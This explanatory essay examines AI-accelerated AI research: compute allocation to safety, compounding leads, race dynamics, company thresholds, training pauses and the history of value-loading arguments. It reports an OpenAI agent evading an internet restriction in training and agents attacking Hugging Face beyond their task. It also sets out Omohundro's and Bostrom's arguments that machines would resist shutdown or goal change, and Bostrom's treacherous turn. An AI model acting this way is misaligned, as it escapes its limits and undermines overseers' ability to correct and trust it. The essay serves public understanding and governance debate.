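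Many AI capabilities can be used to cause harm or prevent it. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says AI can now find critical software vulnerabilities at large scale, which helps defenders but increases the risk to hospitals and power grids. Defenders need to fix these flaws before attackers can exploit them. Suppose defenders get a new model 12 months before attackers get a similar one, and hospitals need nine months to install the fixes. The hospitals finish three months before attackers get the model. If AI progress doubles in speed and attackers get their model after six months, the hospitals are exposed for three months. AI might write the fixes faster, but hospitals would still have to install them without interrupting care.

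Companies can try to remove dangerous abilities from their models, but these often come with useful ones. Lermen cites an experiment in which open models trained on a protected model's answers about chemistry also gained dangerous chemical abilities. Machine unlearning, which suppresses a model's abilities in a chosen area, can make models safer but also removes some useful ones. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that methods for avoiding hazardous capabilities are not always reliable or competitive. A company that uses them may therefore have a less useful product than a rival that doesn't.

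Chan and colleagues mention that a world in which dangerous abilities come first could still be stable if using them would be catastrophic for everyone. Some scholars think nuclear weapons have kept the peace in this way, and others dispute it. Deterrence seems less promising against criminals, who may be hard to identify, or against an AI system acting on its own.

Evidence about the overall balance is poor. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do scientific research, reports that no public benchmark yet measures whether agents that carry out research from start to finish help attackers or defenders more. Until one exists, companies will have to test each new ability for both attack and defense before releasing it.

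### Dividing the computing power

Companies can also change the balance by giving safety research more chips. In a sample week in July 2026, about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI R&D went to safety work, according to Mint. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic considers the estimate conservative and notes that some safety research relies more on human expertise than on chips.

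Safety's share of AI-driven AI R&D was about 12%. This is mild evidence against the argument, because safety should get a smaller share of AI's work if AI helps safety research less than capability research. But the overall figure may include large training runs, which use a lot of computing power and little AI labour. Including them would lower safety's overall share for reasons that have little to do with automation.

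Gan (2026) mentions two more ambitious targets in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. OpenAI pledged in 2023 to spend, over four years, 20% of the computing power it had secured by then on aligning superintelligence. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues argued in 2024 that at least one-third of AI R&D spending should go to safety and ethical use.

Gan, an economist, models a company that starts with 50% of its chips in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers. Extra chips have diminishing returns in both kinds of research. Halving the share for capability research slows it by about 29%. Quadrupling the share for safety research makes learning only 1.5 times as fast, partly because half of the original learning needs no dedicated chips. Combining these assumptions with the earlier example, in which AI speeds up capability research 5.3 times and safety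 research 2.2 times, gives a rough idea of what a new split could achieve:

| Capability / safety / customers | Years of capability work in one year | Years of safety work in one year | Safety work per year of capability work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% / 5% / 45% | 5.3 | 2.2 | 5 months |
| 50% / 20% / 30% | 5.3 | 3.3 | 7 months |
| 35% / 20% / 45% | 4.4 | 3.3 | 9 months |
| 25% / 30% / 45% | 3.7 | 3.7 | 12 months |

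To restore the original balance, the company would have to give safety research six times as many chips and capability research half as many. Moving chips from capability research to safety research speeds up safety research and also slows the work it has to keep up with. Taking chips from customers instead leaves capability research at full speed but costs the company revenue. Both the speed-ups and the returns to extra chips are assumptions, so the table is more useful for comparing choices than for setting a target.

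Timing also matters, because safety knowledge gained early can protect every later model. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses a scenario in which better models make capability research up to ten times as fast, while safety research keeps learning at a constant rate. An index of capability takes about 15 months to reach its halfway point and about three more to reach the end. Safety research reduces the danger at any given level of capability by about 73% in the first 15 months, then reduces the remaining danger by about 23% in the last three. Gan assumes that three-quarters of the total risk falls in those last three months. A company that waits until the dangerous stage to spend more on safety would have very little time to learn anything.

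In his allocation model, Gan starts from a 75% chance of catastrophe. Moving chips from customers to safety research, with more of the effort early on, reduces it to 51%. A starting chance of 25% falls to 14%. Both starting figures are assumptions, but the large remaining risk in each case suggests that a moderate shift of chips would not be enough on its own.

A rule about computing power would also be hard to enforce. Cloud providers can see whether a customer is training a model or running one, but telling safety research from capability research is much harder. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product. A company could meet a 20% target partly by relabeling existing work as safety research.

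## Gaps widen between developers and between laboratories and the public

A company that moves chips from capability research to safety research, or spends an extra month testing a model, loses ground to rivals that don't. Under steady growth, a delay of a given length sets it back by about the same proportion whenever it happens. If growth keeps accelerating, the same delay sets it back more the later it happens, and a small lead can become a very large one.

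A gap also opens between the companies and everyone else. Governments and outside testers see the newest models late or not at all, and most still work no faster than they did before AI began to help with its own development.

### When a lead compounds

Suppose two developers improve their software at the same steady percentage rate, and the leader's software is 1.25 times as good as the follower's. A year later the ratio is still 1.25, because both have multiplied their starting level by the same number.

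If each improvement speeds up the next, a simple curve makes capability proportional to 1/(T − t), where t is the time in months and T is the month in which the curve would reach infinity. If T is 12 for the leader and 15 for the follower, the leader's capability is (15 − t)/(12 − t) times the follower's. The table compares this with steady growth and with a fading loop, in which both developers add the same fixed amount each month.

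| Type of growth | Leader's advantage at the start | Month 6 | Month 9 | Month 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fading | 1.25 | 1.17 | 1.14 | 1.13 |
| Steady | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Accelerating | 1.25 | 1.5 | 2 | 4 |

In the accelerating case, the follower still reaches each level exactly three months after the leader, but the leader makes little progress in three months at first and a great deal near the end.

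This curve is extreme. In the growth model that economists use for self-improvement, it corresponds to a growth rate that doubles every time the software does. In the milder accelerating example, where the growth rate rises by about 7% per doubling, a three-month lead would amount to a ratio of about 1.4 at the start and 1.7 three years later. METR's estimate that Anthropic has doubled its pace is not enough to determine which curve is more accurate. A single doubling would raise a three-month lead from about 4 ECI points to about 8, where it would stay.

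Real growth also levels off eventually, and the follower then reaches the same level three months late. The leader gains a lasting advantage only if it uses the three months to do something its rivals can't undo, such as buying up scarce chips or securing a government's exclusive backing.

### What narrows a lead

Technical advances are hard to keep secret. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, including 11 current or former staff of the leading AI companies. Three doubted that a company could stay ahead by keeping its models to itself, because employees change jobs, spies steal secrets and other teams make the same discoveries. When a company sells access to a model, rivals can also train their own models on its answers, which researchers call distillation.

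Copying limits the gap only if it is fast enough. If leaks let the follower match what the leader had two months earlier, the ratio in month 11 of the accelerating example would be 3 instead of 4. If copying took one month, the ratio would be 2. To hold it at 1.25, the follower would have to copy the leader's work within about a week, and an engineer who changes jobs usually takes longer than that to start work.

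Computing power also restricts how quickly a leading developer can pull ahead, and researchers raised it as a possible limit on automated research in 11 of the interviews. A leader with better software but no more chips than its rival still has to wait for its experiments to run. This limit is weaker if the leader also has more chips, or can buy them with revenue from its better models.

The evidence so far doesn't show one company pulling far ahead of the others. METR's speed-up estimate was lower when it included models from all developers, and some of Anthropic's progress may have been catching up.

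Better security could make leads last longer. Rodriguez explains that Anthropic plans to make its AI much harder to steal by the time AI doubles its pace of progress. That is sensible, because a thief could run a stolen model without its safeguards, but it would also close off one way rivals catch up.

### Pressure to skip safeguards

In the accelerating example, a leader that spends an extra month on testing moves its T from 12 to 13. A delay at the start leaves its software 8% worse than it would otherwise have been, a delay in month 9 leaves it 25% worse, and one in month 11 leaves it 50% worse. The extra month also uses up a third of its lead. The leader is therefore most tempted to skip the tests when its models are most powerful and the tests matter most.

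Human review comes under the same pressure. One professor interviewed by Field and colleagues expected that once AI could run complete research cycles, "the human will become the bottleneck" and companies would do all they could to remove people from the process. Only three interviewees raised commercial pressure to use automated research quickly. After those interviews, Jacob Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives".

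People often describe this race as a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each side does better by competing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither competed. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) tests that description with a simple model. Two parties, which could be companies or countries, each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. Starting is worth 1 to the party that starts, but each process started does expected damage *d* to both parties.

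If the damage adds up, a party that starts gains 1 but does damage *d* to both itself and the other party. Each party therefore does better by starting whenever *d* is below 1, whatever the other does. If both start, each ends up with 1 − 2*d*. When *d* is above one half, that is worse for both than if neither had started.

The damage might not add up. Perhaps any such process would end in disaster or none would, so that a second one adds no further danger. Each party then gets 1 − *d* if both start, and the results change:

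| Expected damage *d* | If the damage adds up | If a second process adds no damage |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | Both start and each gains 1/2 | Both start and each gains 3/4 |
| 3/4 | Both start and each loses 1/2, though neither would lose anything if both held back | Both start and each gains 1/4 |
| 3/2 | Both hold back, whatever they expect of the other | Each does whatever it expects the other to do |

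Only the case where the damage is 3/4 and adds up when both parties start is a Prisoner's Dilemma. When the damage is 3/2 and doesn't add up, there are two stable outcomes. If both hold back, neither has a reason to start. If both start, each loses 1/2, but neither has a reason to stop alone, because it would suffer the same disaster without the benefits and lose 3/2.

Conitzer compares this last case to two tenants who like candles and share a house that may be extremely flammable. Neither would light a candle if they lived alone, but each may as well do so if the neighbour's candle could burn the house down anyway. He thinks habit could lead people into this situation, if they had lit small, harmless candles for years and the shops then began to sell only large ones. AI companies are similarly used to pushing ahead with less ambitious methods.

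He expects the truth to lie between the two columns. If two processes were one and a half times as dangerous as one, the formulas would produce a Prisoner's Dilemma when damage is between 2/3 and 1. Between 1 and 2, each party would do what it expected the other to do, and above 2 both would hold back.

The type of game affects what kind of agreement could work. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each party gains by cheating, so an agreement needs penalties. In the flammable house, neither wants to cheat as long as it trusts the other, so inspections that show nobody has started may be enough.

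A compounding lead makes it harder for rivals to trust each other. Conitzer assumes that a rival's success affects a party only through the damage, and says that changing this would not affect his argument. That is right if the rival's success matters equally to a party whether or not it has started, but a compounding lead mainly hurts a party that held back alone. Suppose starting brings a benefit of 1 and does 1.25 of damage to both parties, and the damage adds up if both start. Both would normally hold back. If being left behind adds a loss of 0.5, a party that expects its rival to start loses 1.75 by holding back and only 1.5 by starting. Each party may then start because it fears the other will, even though both would prefer that neither did.

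The model leaves out a great deal. Real companies take many small steps instead of pressing one button, although Conitzer points out that a clearly defined red line could turn those steps into a single decision about whether to cross it. The parties may also disagree about the danger. If one believes *d* is 1/4 and the other believes it is 3/2, the first will start, and in the flammable house the second then has reason to follow.

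### Models that outsiders cannot see

Companies have good reasons to keep their best research models to themselves. Of the 20 researchers who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, half expected companies to reserve models that can do AI research for internal use, and a fifth expected companies to release them. The paper's abstract reports that 17 of 25 made the looser prediction that companies or governments will increasingly keep such systems internal.

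The most common reason for not selling a model that speeds up research, given in 12 interviews, was that selling it would also speed up competitors. Scarce chips came up in ten interviews, because a chip that is serving customers can't run experiments. One former employee of a leading company guessed that $100,000 of computing might do research that would otherwise take $1 million in salaries. The need for revenue, a reason to sell, also came up in ten interviews. A startup founder thought people overestimate how likely companies are to keep models secret, since the companies have to raise billions of dollars a year and investors want sales to grow.

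Companies have since done both. Anthropic sells its models widely, but in its 14 August risk report it disclosed an internal system, Model 2, that it has no plans to release, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

Outsiders can see how AI is used to train other AI, but not the results that AI companies get from it. Conitzer asked a publicly available AI to train the largest language model it could from scratch. The AI did this from one short request and then, when asked, tried various improvements. The model it produced was poor, mostly because he had little computing power. Inside AI companies, the same kind of request goes to a stronger model with far more chips. According to Business Today, about 30,000 agents were working at the same time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August.

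Even careful disclosure leaves the public knowing less than the laboratory. The public version of Anthropic's August report put the speed-up at less than a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it said that exceeding a factor of 2 overall "seems plausible". The public learned this only because METR had read the private version.

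Outsiders also find out about problems late. The Next Web reports that filters meant to stop Claude from helping people build biological weapons did not cover 133 million conversations with contractors between May 2025 and April 2026. Anthropic published this in August and deserves credit for doing so, since a less open company might not have told anyone.

Sometimes the company itself is late to notice an acceleration. Zinner compared three versions of the prospectus that Anthropic filed for its stock market listing. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. A week later, it added that this had already happened.

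Withholding a model from the public protects people from misuse by outsiders, but not from a model that misbehaves inside the company or passes its flaws to a successor. It also leaves fewer people who could notice such problems. One interviewee called internal-only use "a big risk factor, because there's just less information."

### Power in fewer hands

If one company had automated AI researchers far better than anyone else's and told nobody, it could hold power that its customers, rivals and government didn't know about. Six of the 25 interviewees raised concentration of power. A former researcher at a leading company feared a "winner-take-all" contest in which the first to automate AI research would permanently control the technology's future.

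MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, treat the use of AI to seize power as a danger separate from AI that escapes control, since even an AI that does exactly what its owners want could help them take over a country. They recommend acting before AI can do this, for example by spreading data centres and the essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries and making sure many parties keep access to the best AI.

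Many interviewees expected something to interrupt a company's progress. Government intervention came up in seven interviews, and one researcher at a leading company imagined the FBI raiding the laboratory. Intervention could stop a company from hoarding its models, though it might simply move the power to whoever controls the government. A more reassuring possibility came up in four interviews. AI companies know little about farming, medicine or law, so they may earn more by selling their models to people who work in those fields than by automating everything themselves.

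Limits on computing power slow the leading developer, but if only a few companies can afford enough chips to compete, those limits also keep everyone else out.

### Institutions that keep their old pace

Researchers raised two worries in most of the interviews. In 18, they said automated AI research would amplify other risks of AI. In 17, they feared AI would outpace people's ability to understand or control it, which Field and colleagues call adaptation lag. The worries are closely related. An AI that can help make a weapon is dangerous however fast AI progresses, but faster progress gives people less time to prepare for it.

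These counts show what researchers chose to talk about, so they are a poor guide to how many hold each view. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and found ten of the 25 participants through personal contacts and recommendations. A single researcher sorted the answers into themes. In sixteen of the interviews, participants also raised doubts that progress would explode, mostly on technical grounds, and academics were more sceptical than company staff. But only two participants clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. The interviews took place before the events of 2026.

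MacAskill and Moorhouse explain adaptation lag with a thought experiment. If every human activity ran ten times as fast, history would follow the same course in less time. In reality, technology can speed up while people and institutions mostly can't. A tenfold speedup in technology alone would be like keeping technology at its normal pace while everyone was awake for only one hour and 40 minutes a day.

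They also imagine the events of the past century squeezed into ten years. At that pace, the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would probably have been quite different and "filled with far more risks."

Much of the delay in institutions is deliberate. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the US drug regulator held its key meeting on the first vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results. The law requires the regulator to give at least 15 days' public notice of such meetings, which lets people prepare and object. Such a rule does little harm when a field changes slowly, but if the field moves ten times faster, as much changes in 15 days as used to change in 150.

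AI policy already shows the same pattern. An international team led by Yoshua Bengio published the first International AI Safety Report, backed by 30 countries, in January 2025. Nine months later, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* why they were publishing an interim update. The best systems' score on one very difficult exam had risen from about 5% to about 25% that year. In the US Senate, John Thune and Amy Klobuchar introduced an AI bill in November 2023 and, according to MINT Research's *Regulation and Frontier Governance* (2026), were planning to move a new one after the August 2026 recess.

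Slow institutions can also delay some harms. Conitzer quotes a post by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic, who expect bottlenecks to set the pace of change for most people. They argue that more intelligence can't shorten the decades it takes to see a drug's long-term effects, or make an election happen before the constitution allows. If hospitals, courts and factories take years to adopt a new technology, any harm that depends on adoption arrives slowly too.

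This argument works best for changes that need people's cooperation. Attackers can use AI to break into a hospital's computers without the hospital adopting anything, and a company can use a new model to help develop its next one without anyone's approval. Institutions therefore do least to slow the harms that could arrive fastest.

Better AI could also help institutions catch up, and the interim safety report shows that people can change their own schedules. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI advisers to help significantly, but still think that human thinking and official timetables will limit good decisions. They argue for doing the slow work early, including making it easier for governments to use advanced AI. They don't claim that rapid progress is worse overall than progress at the usual pace.

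### The companies' own thresholds

Most of the rules meant to handle fast AI research are ones that companies wrote for themselves. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has a threshold for automated research that the company can reach in two ways. One is a model that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The other is a doubling of the pace of progress, and Zinner sets out its conditions:

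- Anthropic observes or expects the doubling.
- It is plausible that automated research causes a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to extra staff or chips.
- If the trend continues, even greater acceleration seems likely.

The word "expects" matters because test scores reflect faster progress only after the research behind it is finished. A company that waited for the scores would act late.

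People who have seen much of the same evidence disagree about when Anthropic reached the threshold. In August the company said it had not. METR thought it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed it. Zinner says most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic lean towards thinking they had not. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes Cotra, who concluded from METR's assessment and the policy that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold.

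On 9 November, Anthropic said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain." The next day, it told investors that the company had met it. The statements are compatible because the first is about a single model and the second is about what the company expects from future models. But Anthropic did not say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. It had also redacted its forecasts from METR's assessment, so nobody outside the company can check the basis for the decision.

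METR's judgement was about 15 July, and Anthropic's announcement came nearly four months later. At twice the old pace, AI would advance as much in that time as it previously did in almost eight months. A threshold that is hard to interpret therefore loses much of its value as a warning, even if everyone involved is honest.

Reaching the threshold mainly commits Anthropic to closer monitoring. The company plans to record all critical AI development and use AI to look for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic tests of its models' alignment and better internal attempts to break its safeguards. Some of this monitoring is already running. Business Today reports that an automated monitor checks agents' actions on the main internal platform before they take effect, that it blocked about one decision in 47,000 in August,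 and that about 50 high-priority cases a week reach human reviewers.

The steps Zinner lists are useful precautions, but none of them limits the pace of development. Anthropic recommends stricter measures for the whole industry but says it can't commit to following them alone. The 14-day wait that Amodei announced on 30 November does limit the pace a little.

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "High" level for self-improvement if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. The "Critical" level requires fully automated AI research. One sign of it would be improving models by a full generation five times as fast as in 2024, sustained for several months. A company working at twice its old pace would meet Anthropic's measure of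 speed but be far below OpenAI's measure for Critical. In August 2026 Axios reported that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules after the Hugging Face incident, so the levels may change.

Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) argue in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* that companies should not decide alone what is safe enough, because everyone bears the risk. They want government, academia and civil society to set and oversee the thresholds, as happens in other industries that could cause irreversible harm. Their objection is stronger now that two companies define dangerous acceleration so differently.

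The researchers Field and colleagues interviewed were split on red lines of any kind, meaning limits that would trigger a strong response from developers or governments. The main difficulty, a forecasting researcher explained, is that a precise line, such as a benchmark score, can be checked but becomes a worse measure of the danger over time, while a line such as "autonomous self-improvement" describes the danger but is hard to measure. Researchers had already published a line of the vaguer kind in a consensus statement from Beijing: "No AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval." A company could meet that requirement by having a manager click a button to approve.

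### Calls to slow down and pauses in training

In June 2026 Anthropic argued that the world should keep open the option to slow or pause development of the most advanced AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns Claude AI is building itself faster than expected*. An open letter called *Pacing the Frontier* followed on 28 July. Its signatories wanted the US government to back an international effort to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development." MINT Research cites a count of 1,134 signatories from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta on the first day, including Amodei.

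On 12 September Amodei urged the industry to make its models more capable at a slower pace so that safety work could catch up, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Donald Trump and Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, disagreed.

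METR was working inside Anthropic at the time, collecting the data that would show the company's pace had doubled. Anthropic was also preparing what could be the largest stock market listing ever. A cynic would say that Amodei didn't mean it. Conitzer's game offers another explanation, which is that a party can believe both sides should stop and still have good reason not to stop alone. Anthropic would act the same way in either case, so its actions can't show which explanation is right. A promise that binds only if rivals make the same promise would be better evidence.

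Companies stopped some work in 2026, mostly in response to incidents rather than the general pace of development. OpenAI said on 18 August that it had put a two-week pause on the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, Axios reported. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic stopped outside tests of its models' hacking ability and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. On 20 September an OpenAI agent got round a restriction on internet access during training and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI then widened its pause to cover other training, testing and use of tools by its most capable models, and the Associated Press reported that it would resume training only when confident in additional safeguards.

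These pauses show that a company in a race can stop valuable work for weeks when it sees a specific danger. A two-week stop would use up about a sixth of a three-month lead. The pauses are weaker evidence that companies could agree to go slower for years, because each company decided alone, chose what to pause and could restart when it wanted.

It is also unclear under what conditions starting recursive self-improvement would make sense. In October, Conitzer joined a working group to list these conditions at an event held by FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit. The suggestions ranged from fixing weaknesses in computer security to deeply understanding how to align more advanced AI with what is good for humanity. Conitzer thinks some members pictured a stronger version of today's AI, others AI that runs its own factories, and others AI whose reasoning no human could follow. Better computer security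 would help a great deal with the first kind of AI but hardly at all with the last.

### Arguments against slowing

Opponents of a slowdown can accept Conitzer's model and still conclude that companies should go ahead, if they think the danger is small compared with the benefits. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry about rapid progress but also expect that it could bring much longer healthy lives and great material wealth. Each year of delay would deny those benefits to the people who would have received them that year. The disagreement is then about the size of *d*, which nobody can reliably measure. Conitzer doesn't think people understand the risks well enough to call the process safe.

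Others doubt the warnings because a company about to sell shares benefits if its product seems almost too powerful to release. Conitzer agrees that scepticism of company claims is healthy but wonders whether any firm would choose to advertise how much damage its product could do. METR's findings also weaken this objection, since METR has no shares to sell, but the public can't see most of the evidence behind those findings.

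A limit set in advance could also be in the wrong place. One researcher at a leading company told Field and colleagues that any threshold chosen now might look "pretty silly" later. AI might automate much of the research without anything dramatic happening, and a ban would then have blocked useful progress needlessly. Another interviewee said that a red line drawn too early holds back beneficial work, while one drawn too late is useless when people need it. This is a good argument against rules that nobody can revise, but it is less persuasive against temporary limits, which a government could lift once the evidence improved.

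Enforcement is probably the hardest problem. Some interviewees thought that checking compliance would require authoritarian control or unjustifiable surveillance. If only the most careful companies slowed down, the least careful ones would take the lead. People often make this argument about China, but a professor there told Field and colleagues that Chinese AI companies focus on applications and profit, and that the public is sceptical of an intelligence explosion. This is one interviewee's view, and the researchers caution that their data on other countries is limited.

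Interviewees disagreed about red lines, but almost all favoured transparency measures, such as mandatory reports on how far companies have automated their research or more visibility into the models they use internally. Business Today reports that Anthropic wants other laboratories to publish figures comparable to its own, but acknowledges that the industry has no standard method and that AI systems would be grading AI work. Reporting does not slow anyone down by itself, but in the version of Conitzer's game where each party does what it expects the other to do, reliable information about a rival could be enough for both to hold back.

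## How these risks differ from the older problem of value loading

Writers worried about self-improving machines long before any company used AI to build AI. They mostly expected one large danger, that people would fail to give such a machine the right goals before it became too powerful to correct. Researchers call this problem value loading. On that view, rushed tests and overloaded reviewers matter much less than the first machine's goals. Parts of the older argument no longer fit the way companies build AI, but it could become relevant again if they automate all their research.

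### From Good to Bostrom

The concern is as old as the idea of an intelligence explosion. According to *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments by lukeprog (2012), Good wrote in 1959 that such an explosion could end in utopia or in the extermination of the human race, and he thought the important thing was to give machines "the aim of serving human beings." In a paper written in 1965, Good (1966) called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". According to Gizmodo, people who quote the passage usually drop that condition. They also skip the paper's opening sentence, where Good claimed that human survival depends on building the machine early.

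By 1970 Good had explained why people could not rely on switching the machine off. He suggested that it could recommend its own operators, picking well-paid older men who did not fear losing their jobs, and later replace them with robots. He concluded that people should watch a machine's motivation, as they do with politicians.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) argued in *The basic AI drives* that almost all advanced systems would protect their utility functions from change. A utility function gives every possible outcome a number, and the system chooses the actions that it expects to lead to the highest numbers. Omohundro (2009) explains in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a talk on the paper, that a system that rewrites itself changes everything it will do from then on, and that it judges each possible rewrite by its current goals. A book-loving machine would refuse an arsonist's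 offer of an upgrade that would make it want to burn books, because after the upgrade it would act against everything it now values. A chess robot would try to stop people from turning it off for a similar reason, because it can't play chess while it is off.

Omohundro expected self-improving machines to make their goals explicit even if their designers had not. A machine that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis would travel in circles and waste its resources. If it examined itself, it would want to remove faults like this and make sure its later versions knew exactly which goals to serve. He allowed a few exceptions. For example, a machine might deliberately add a taste for revenge to its goals and show this to its rivals to deter them from harming it.

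The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its standard form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He argued that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, which he called the orthogonality thesis. A brilliant machine could care only about counting the grains of sand on one island. Bostrom thought a machine with a simple goal like this would be easier to build than one with humanlike values. Whatever its final goal, a machine is more likely to achieve it if it keeps that goal, so it has a reason to prevent changes to it.

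The hardest part of value loading is deciding which values to give the machine. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) was an early attempt to design an AI with benevolent goals. He came to think that human values have no simple core from which the rest follows, so an AI that behaves well in familiar situations could still go badly wrong in a new one. In one of his examples, the designers capture every human value except boredom, and the AI fills the future with repeats of a single perfect experience. Jack Williamson had told a similar story in his 1947 novelette *With Folded Hands*, where robots ordered to serve people and guard them from harm interfere in every part of life and lobotomise those who resist.

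In *The Value Loading Problem*, Yudkowsky (2015) explained that he focused on superintelligence because so much is at stake, and said he was not claiming it would arrive soon. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* linked value loading to the possibility of a fast takeoff, in which a machine goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it within minutes, hours or days. The leading project could then gain a decisive lead over the rest of the world before anyone had time to respond. According to an IEET summary of the book, Bostrom also included goal preservation among the subgoals that almost any intelligent machine would adopt.

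### The argument as four premises

Together, these texts support an argument with four premises:

1. One AI system improves itself so quickly that no rival or institution can restrain it.
2. The system has definite final goals, which govern everything it does.
3. People have one chance to set those goals, before the system becomes far more capable than they are.
4. Afterwards the system protects its goals, so people can't correct them.

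If all four are true, any serious mistake in the goals is permanent, and safety depends almost entirely on value loading. The argument is considerably weaker if any one of them is false. If several systems are similarly strong, the others might contain a bad one. If people can try again, they can learn from their mistakes.

The need to succeed on the first attempt comes mainly from the speed of the takeoff. Omohundro argued that a machine would have a motive to resist correction, but a weak machine with that motive could not resist for long. Most of the early disagreement was therefore about how fast the takeoff would be.

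### Whether people would get a second chance

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects a long argument about whether a single project could pull far ahead of the rest of the world in a short time. Eliezer Yudkowsky thought it could. Robin Hanson, an economist, doubted this and expected progress to come from many developers who build on one another's work.

Paul Christiano, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, made the best-known case for a gradual takeoff in a 2018 essay. He reasoned that before anyone builds an AI that is excellent at research, somebody will probably build one that is mediocre at it, and that even the mediocre one will speed up progress. He expected the world economy to double over a full four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, roughly six times today's rate, so even in his "slow" takeoff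 the world economy would grow faster than it ever has.

On this path, people use weak systems before strong ones, so they can see how the weak systems misbehave, learn to correct them, and apply those lessons to the next ones. The main objection is that a capable system might behave well while people can still stop it and badly once they can't, which Bostrom called a treacherous turn. Experience with weaker systems could then create false confidence.

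So far, events have looked more like Christiano's path than Yudkowsky's. Several companies have models of similar ability, and they have released many flawed ones and corrected some of the flaws. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI could still stop them and pause its training. But progress that starts gradually may not stay gradual, and Christiano is now much more worried.

Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) describes him as the founder of the Alignment Research Center and a former adviser to the US government's AI standards centre. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) contrasts his new warning with his long-held belief that AI would take off fairly gradually and that people would make it safe. In *Personal statement on joining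 the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano sees a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term. He calls the evidence very uncertain, but thinks the six months after full automation could bring more algorithmic progress than the nearly ten years since the invention of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models.

Christiano puts the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years. Those figures imply a risk of about 6% in each of the second and third years, so he expects the danger to grow. He presents the numbers as his subjective beliefs and says he has no model that could produce precise ones.

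His warning is compatible with his 2018 essay. Companies did build mediocre AI researchers first, as he predicted, and people have had years to learn from them. He now doubts that the industry has learned enough to handle what comes next.

### What language models changed

Developers train a language model on large amounts of human text and then adjust its behaviour, rather than writing a utility function for it. Whatever goals it has emerge from that process. The text contains many examples of what people care about, so a current model can explain at length why Williamson's robots are a nightmare. In that sense, getting human values into a machine looks much easier than Yudkowsky feared.

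Defenders of the older argument can reply that they never doubted a superintelligent machine would understand human values. Under the orthogonality thesis, a machine could understand those values perfectly and still pursue something else. Language models have solved part of the specification problem, but it is still uncertain whether a model will act on the values it can describe.

In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), distinguishes goal alignment from value alignment. A goal-aligned AI tries to accomplish the goal it has been given. A value-aligned AI holds broad principles and applies them sensibly when its instructions are unclear or conflicting, or when it faces a situation unlike anything in its training. Pachocki regards this kind of generalisation as the fundamental challenge, and he thinks a satisfactory theory of it is unlikely to arrive soon without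 help from more powerful AI.

Pachocki's example is the Hugging Face incident. The agents respected one boundary by not trying to trick people into helping them, but they attacked systems outside their task, against the spirit of values OpenAI had taught them in other settings. This is a single incident in a hacking test, but it fits Yudkowsky's prediction that good behaviour in familiar cases may not carry over to new ones.

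Companies mostly use two approaches to teach models values, and Pachocki describes a weakness in each. They can reward behaviour that an AI judge finds consistent with a written set of principles. This works well on average but depends on training that covers the right situations. They can also steer a model towards the well-behaved parts of what it learned from human text. That can fail if the model is then trained hard on difficult objectives, because it may learn to use good-sounding reasoning to justify whatever achieves the goal. Pachocki thinks this probably happened in recent security incidents with another company's model. He also reports that Astra is significantly better aligned than its predecessor, so progress is possible.

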